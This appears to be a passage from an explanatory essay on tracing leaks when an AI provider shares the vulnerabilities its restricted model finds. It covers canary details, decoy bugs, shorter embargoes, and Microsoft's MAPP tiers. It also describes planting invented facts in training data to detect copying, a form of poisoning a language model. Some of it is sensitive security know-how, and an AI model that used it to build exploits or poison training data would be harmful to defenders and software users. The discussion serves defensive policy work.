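Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina also let the company add fake records. The idea comes from mailing lists, whose owners include a few of their own addresses so that the post they receive shows them who is using the list. Fake records can do less harm than changes to real ones because they don't describe real people. Changing a real patient's medical record, for example, could endanger that patient.

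An invented flaw is more harmful because people act on it. If the provider put a false report among Ines's results, she might spend a day trying to reproduce it and then send it to Tarnpack's maintainers, who may already have more reports than they can handle.

Juels (2013) discusses two properties of decoys, indistinguishability and secrecy. For findings, indistinguishability would mean that a false report looks like a real one, and secrecy would mean that users don't know which reports are false. But Ines and the outsider can examine the same library with similar models, so if she can quickly recognise a false report, the outsider can too. If neither can, the report wastes the time of every defender who receives it.

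The provider might instead change one detail in a true report. It could plant an error like the four-gigabyte limit, with a different size for each user. Because this canary is in the content rather than the wording, it would survive translation, summary and retelling in conversation.

The canary would probably not survive in a working exploit. An outsider who believes the false size will build a huge archive, see that the attack works and eventually try a smaller one, which is easier to send. When that works too, the outsider will remove the size limit from the code. A model that tests its own exploits could discover that a smaller archive works without being asked to check. An investigator who sees the outsider's first messages or an offer to sell the flaw might still find the canary there.

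The error could do real damage. Ines's company might postpone its defences because it never handles archives that large. If she passed the detail on to the maintainers, they might write a patch that checks only large archives.

A true detail avoids that danger. Suppose four types of archive can all trigger the Tarnpack flaw, and the provider mentions a different type to each of four groups of ten members. If the outsider builds the exploit with the type mentioned in the tip, that type narrows the list from forty members to ten.

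But someone who understands that Tarnpack trusts the length in the header can use any of the four types, and a random choice will point to the wrong group three times out of four. If half of all outsiders follow the tip and half choose at random, the exploit will point to the wrong ten members in three cases out of eight, and the investigator could not easily recognise those cases. An exploit by someone who found the flaw independently would also appear to point to one of the groups.

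Canaries made of facts are most useful in the first hours after a leak, before the outsider has tested or understood the tip.

### Decoy flaws

A decoy would pass a test if the software really contained it. Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018), in *Chaff Bugs*, built a system that adds such flaws to software, though to waste attackers' time rather than to trace leaks. The flaws are memory errors that look dangerous but should at worst crash the program, without giving an attacker control. Some overwrite only a variable that the program never uses. Others can write only harmless values, because checks scattered through the program remove the dangerous ones first.

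Hu and colleagues added between 864 and 1,000 of these decoys to each of three real programs. They then ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, for 24 hours. The fuzzer found 55 decoys in the web server nginx, 350 in the file-identification program `file` and 315 in the audio library libFLAC. When they triggered all the decoys themselves, a common tool for sorting crashes rated every one exploitable or probably exploitable.

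The method would not work for Tarnpack, because Hu and colleagues exclude open-source software. Developers would be unlikely to want to work on code full of deliberate bugs, and a later change could make a harmless bug dangerous. The provider also doesn't produce Tarnpack, so it has no opportunity to add bugs.

A company that sells closed software could put a different decoy in each customer's copy. If an outsider then tried to use a decoy found only in the power company's copy, this would suggest a link to that company, even if the attack code was new. But the outsider might have stolen the software and examined it, so the attempt would not show that anyone had leaked the model's report. The outsider would also notice that the decoy didn't work on anyone else's copy.

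Skilled attackers might not be fooled for long. Hu and colleagues concede that many signs distinguish their decoys from real bugs, and they left that problem for later work. The decoys are also meant to waste attackers' time, but models can now do some of the work that used to take up that time. Defenders who scan their own software would have to sort through the same decoys.

### Invented facts in training data

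Nobody can test a claim about a thing that doesn't exist. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, used such claims to find out whether a developer had trained a model on protected text. Their main example is the Heritage Pie, an invented dessert from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. The method has four steps:

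1. A model invents a name and a list of possible values for each attribute, such as 50 countries. A program picks one value from each list at random.
2. Another model writes many differently worded documents about the invented thing, and the owner of the protected text hides them on the website.
3. A developer who copies the website trains a new model on the documents along with everything else.
4. The owner tests whether the new model finds the planted combination easier to predict than 1,000 other combinations.

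The test uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text:

z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

A score below −1.7 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Cui and colleagues continued training OLMo-7B, an existing open model, on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about the pie. The model scored −5.4, and still scored −4.6 after further training on trivia questions. When they asked it about the pie, it gave the planted answers 76.5% of the time.

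This mark is in the meaning of the text, so it can survive rewording that would destroy a green-list watermark. Four attributes with 50 options each also allow 6.25 million combinations, enough to give every member of a large programme a different pie, although Cui and colleagues did not test that use.

The method doesn't transfer well to vulnerabilities. Nothing about the fictional Heritage Pie looks suspicious, and a model has nothing to check it against, but anyone can check a claim about Tarnpack against its code. Cui and colleagues also hide their documents from ordinary visitors, so no honest reader is misled. The provider can't do the same, because Ines has to see a detail before she can repeat it.

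Planting an invented fact might help in the narrower case of a member who secretly trains a model on thousands of the restricted model's answers. The provider could repeat the fact across those answers and later ask the new model about it. Honest members would see the fact too, so it would have to be something they could safely ignore, which rules out most statements about software security.

### Descriptions instead of code

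Microsoft took a simpler approach with MAPP, its early-warning programme for security firms. In July 2025, after the SharePoint attacks, it cut back what some partners receive, a change Bloomberg reported in August (Bloomberg Tax, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). The restriction applies in countries that require firms to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. A partner that obeys such a law may have to share what it receives with its government, even if everyone who works there is honest.

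Microsoft now sends these partners "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch, instead of proof-of-concept code, Windows Central (2025) reported. Partners had previously received details usually two weeks before the monthly patches (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme.

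Microsoft now lists four tiers, and gives the affected partners slightly more notice than Windows Central described:

| Tier | When guidance arrives | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| MAPP Entry | 6 hours before the patches | Those under mandatory reporting laws, who get no proof-of-concept code |
| MAPP Entry+ | 24 hours before | Other new partners |
| MAPP ANS | 5 days before | Experienced partners that share data on threats |
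| MAPP Validate | Not stated | Invited partners that help test the guidance |

A leaked description is less useful to an attacker than leaked code, but it contains no identifier like the case number that helped trace the 2012 leak. Partners who receive only a description also lose the proof-of-concept code that Microsoft supplies so they can test their protections.

It's unclear how much the missing source code hinders an attacker. Current models can usually write a proof of concept from a description in CyberGym, but there they also have the source code, which Microsoft doesn't publish for Windows. A "more general" description may also omit details that the benchmark includes. The shorter notice probably protects more, since an outsider who needs a day to write an exploit gains little from six hours' warning.

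The staggered dates could also help with attribution. If an attack begins three days before the patch, partners in the two Entry tiers can't have learned of the flaw from their own MAPP notices. This holds even if the attacker has completely rewritten the code. But an attack that begins an hour before the patch doesn't rule out any of the four tiers, and whenever an attack begins, the attacker may have found the flaw independently.

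Microsoft may also use marks that it doesn't mention. Its spokesman David Cuddy, quoted by Paganini, said the company takes steps "both known and confidential" to prevent misuse. An AI provider could likewise stagger the dates on which it tells members about flaws it finds itself, but members told later would be exposed for longer. It couldn't choose when Ines learned of the Tarnpack flaw, because her own session found it.

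### Shorter embargoes

If the Tarnpack flaw leaks on day nine of a 90-day embargo, an outsider could have 81 days to use it before it becomes public. With a 14-day embargo, the outsider would have five. A shorter embargo also gives outsiders less time to find the flaw independently. It should mean fewer cases to investigate, but it doesn't necessarily make a leak easier to trace, since the chances of a leak and of independent discovery may fall together.

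The Linux kernel has gone furthest in this direction. On 6 May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads its development, proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI be treated as public. Tarreau (2026) replied in *Documentation* that this would help the kernel's security list a lot, though he had a reservation. The documentation for Linux 7.1 includes such a rule, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

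The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* tells anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, on the grounds that several researchers tend to find such bugs simultaneously, often on the same day. Reporters should still not publish a reproducer, which is the input or code that triggers the bug. Like Microsoft, the kernel team holds back the code, but it lets everyone read the description. Since the description is public, it cannot leak, and there is no set of recipients to investigate.

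Other projects have similar views. In the oss-security debate, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle said the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that look up internet addresses, were among those who seemed to agree. Jeremy Stanley, whose projects already limit embargoes to 90 days, wrote that the large number of reports had left their private procedures "bursting at the seams".

ROI AI, the company that had seen few duplicates, objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers, while private reports let maintainers work at their own pace. It accepted that maintainers could prepare a fix in public if they left out the sensitive details. Linux distributors also have a practical reason for some secrecy. According to older Linux kernel guidance, they usually want at least a few days to test a patch so that they can release a fixed kernel when the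 flaw becomes public.

The kernel's rule makes most sense for flaws that many people can find with their own models. A restricted model may find some that other models miss. In the Windows kernel experiment, most of the extra flaws that GPT-6 Sol found in repeated searches turned up in only one run. Publishing a flaw like that on the first day would reveal it to attackers who might not have found it for years. A provider could repeat the search with generally available models before deciding how soon to publish.

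### Fixes instead of findings

A short embargo does little good if the patch isn't ready when it ends. Sending a fix with each finding could help maintainers finish the patch in time. According to Slashdot, the new kernel guidance calls for people who find bugs with AI to propose and test a fix.

Maintainers still have to check the fix carefully. Brian May warned on the mailing list that a simple patch that looks good can hide a serious problem. He pointed to a change that Debian, a Linux distribution, made to the OpenSSL encryption library in 2006. The change made OpenSSL produce keys that attackers could guess, and nobody noticed for well over a year.

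The provider could go further and tell most members nothing until the maintainers release the patch. Members would then receive a new version of Tarnpack with no report attached. If someone leaked that version before its release, an outsider could still find the flaw by comparing it with the old one. After the release, outsiders wouldn't need a leak because, as the Firefox tests showed, a model can often work out the flaw from the public code change, sometimes weeks before users receive the fix.

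Bagnall drew the opposite conclusion to the kernel team. He thought that because models make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, it had become more important for everyone to patch at the same time. He also noticed that the difficulty of updating depends heavily on the software. His colleagues' workstations install small updates automatically, while some engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running data centres. If Ines's power company can install updates only during planned shutdowns, the patch may help attackers before it protects the company.

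A patch can also be incomplete, in which case it shows attackers where to look while users believe they are safe. ProPublica reported that hackers got around Microsoft's first SharePoint patch in 2025.

### The case for telling more people

Microsoft has kept MAPP going through three suspected leaks because early warnings let security firms protect customers faster. It checks that partners use the warnings for this purpose by requiring reports after 10 days and again after 30. The 30-day report must list the flaws they built protections for and include data on how those protections performed.

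Wide sharing makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a flaw, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and over 99% with 5,000. A provider that warns thousands of organisations should therefore expect the information to get out. The warning may still be worthwhile if most of the organisations can protect themselves before that happens.

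Whether to keep a flaw secret also depends on what outsiders already know. If cheap models find the flaw in nearly every search, attackers may have it too, and secrecy mostly keeps it from smaller organisations that can't search for themselves. Gottheimer had a similar concern about hospitals and utilities without access to Mythos. If thousands of searches fail to find the flaw, there is a much better argument for telling only the maintainers until the patch is ready.

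Sometimes the provider can warn people without explaining the flaw, but such warnings are less useful. Advice to block archives whose headers state a false length would protect Tarnpack's users well, but it would also reveal almost all of the flaw to an attacker. Advice to stop opening archives from strangers until the next update would reveal little more than the library's name. An office might be able to follow that advice for a week, but a company that receives archives from customers all day could not.
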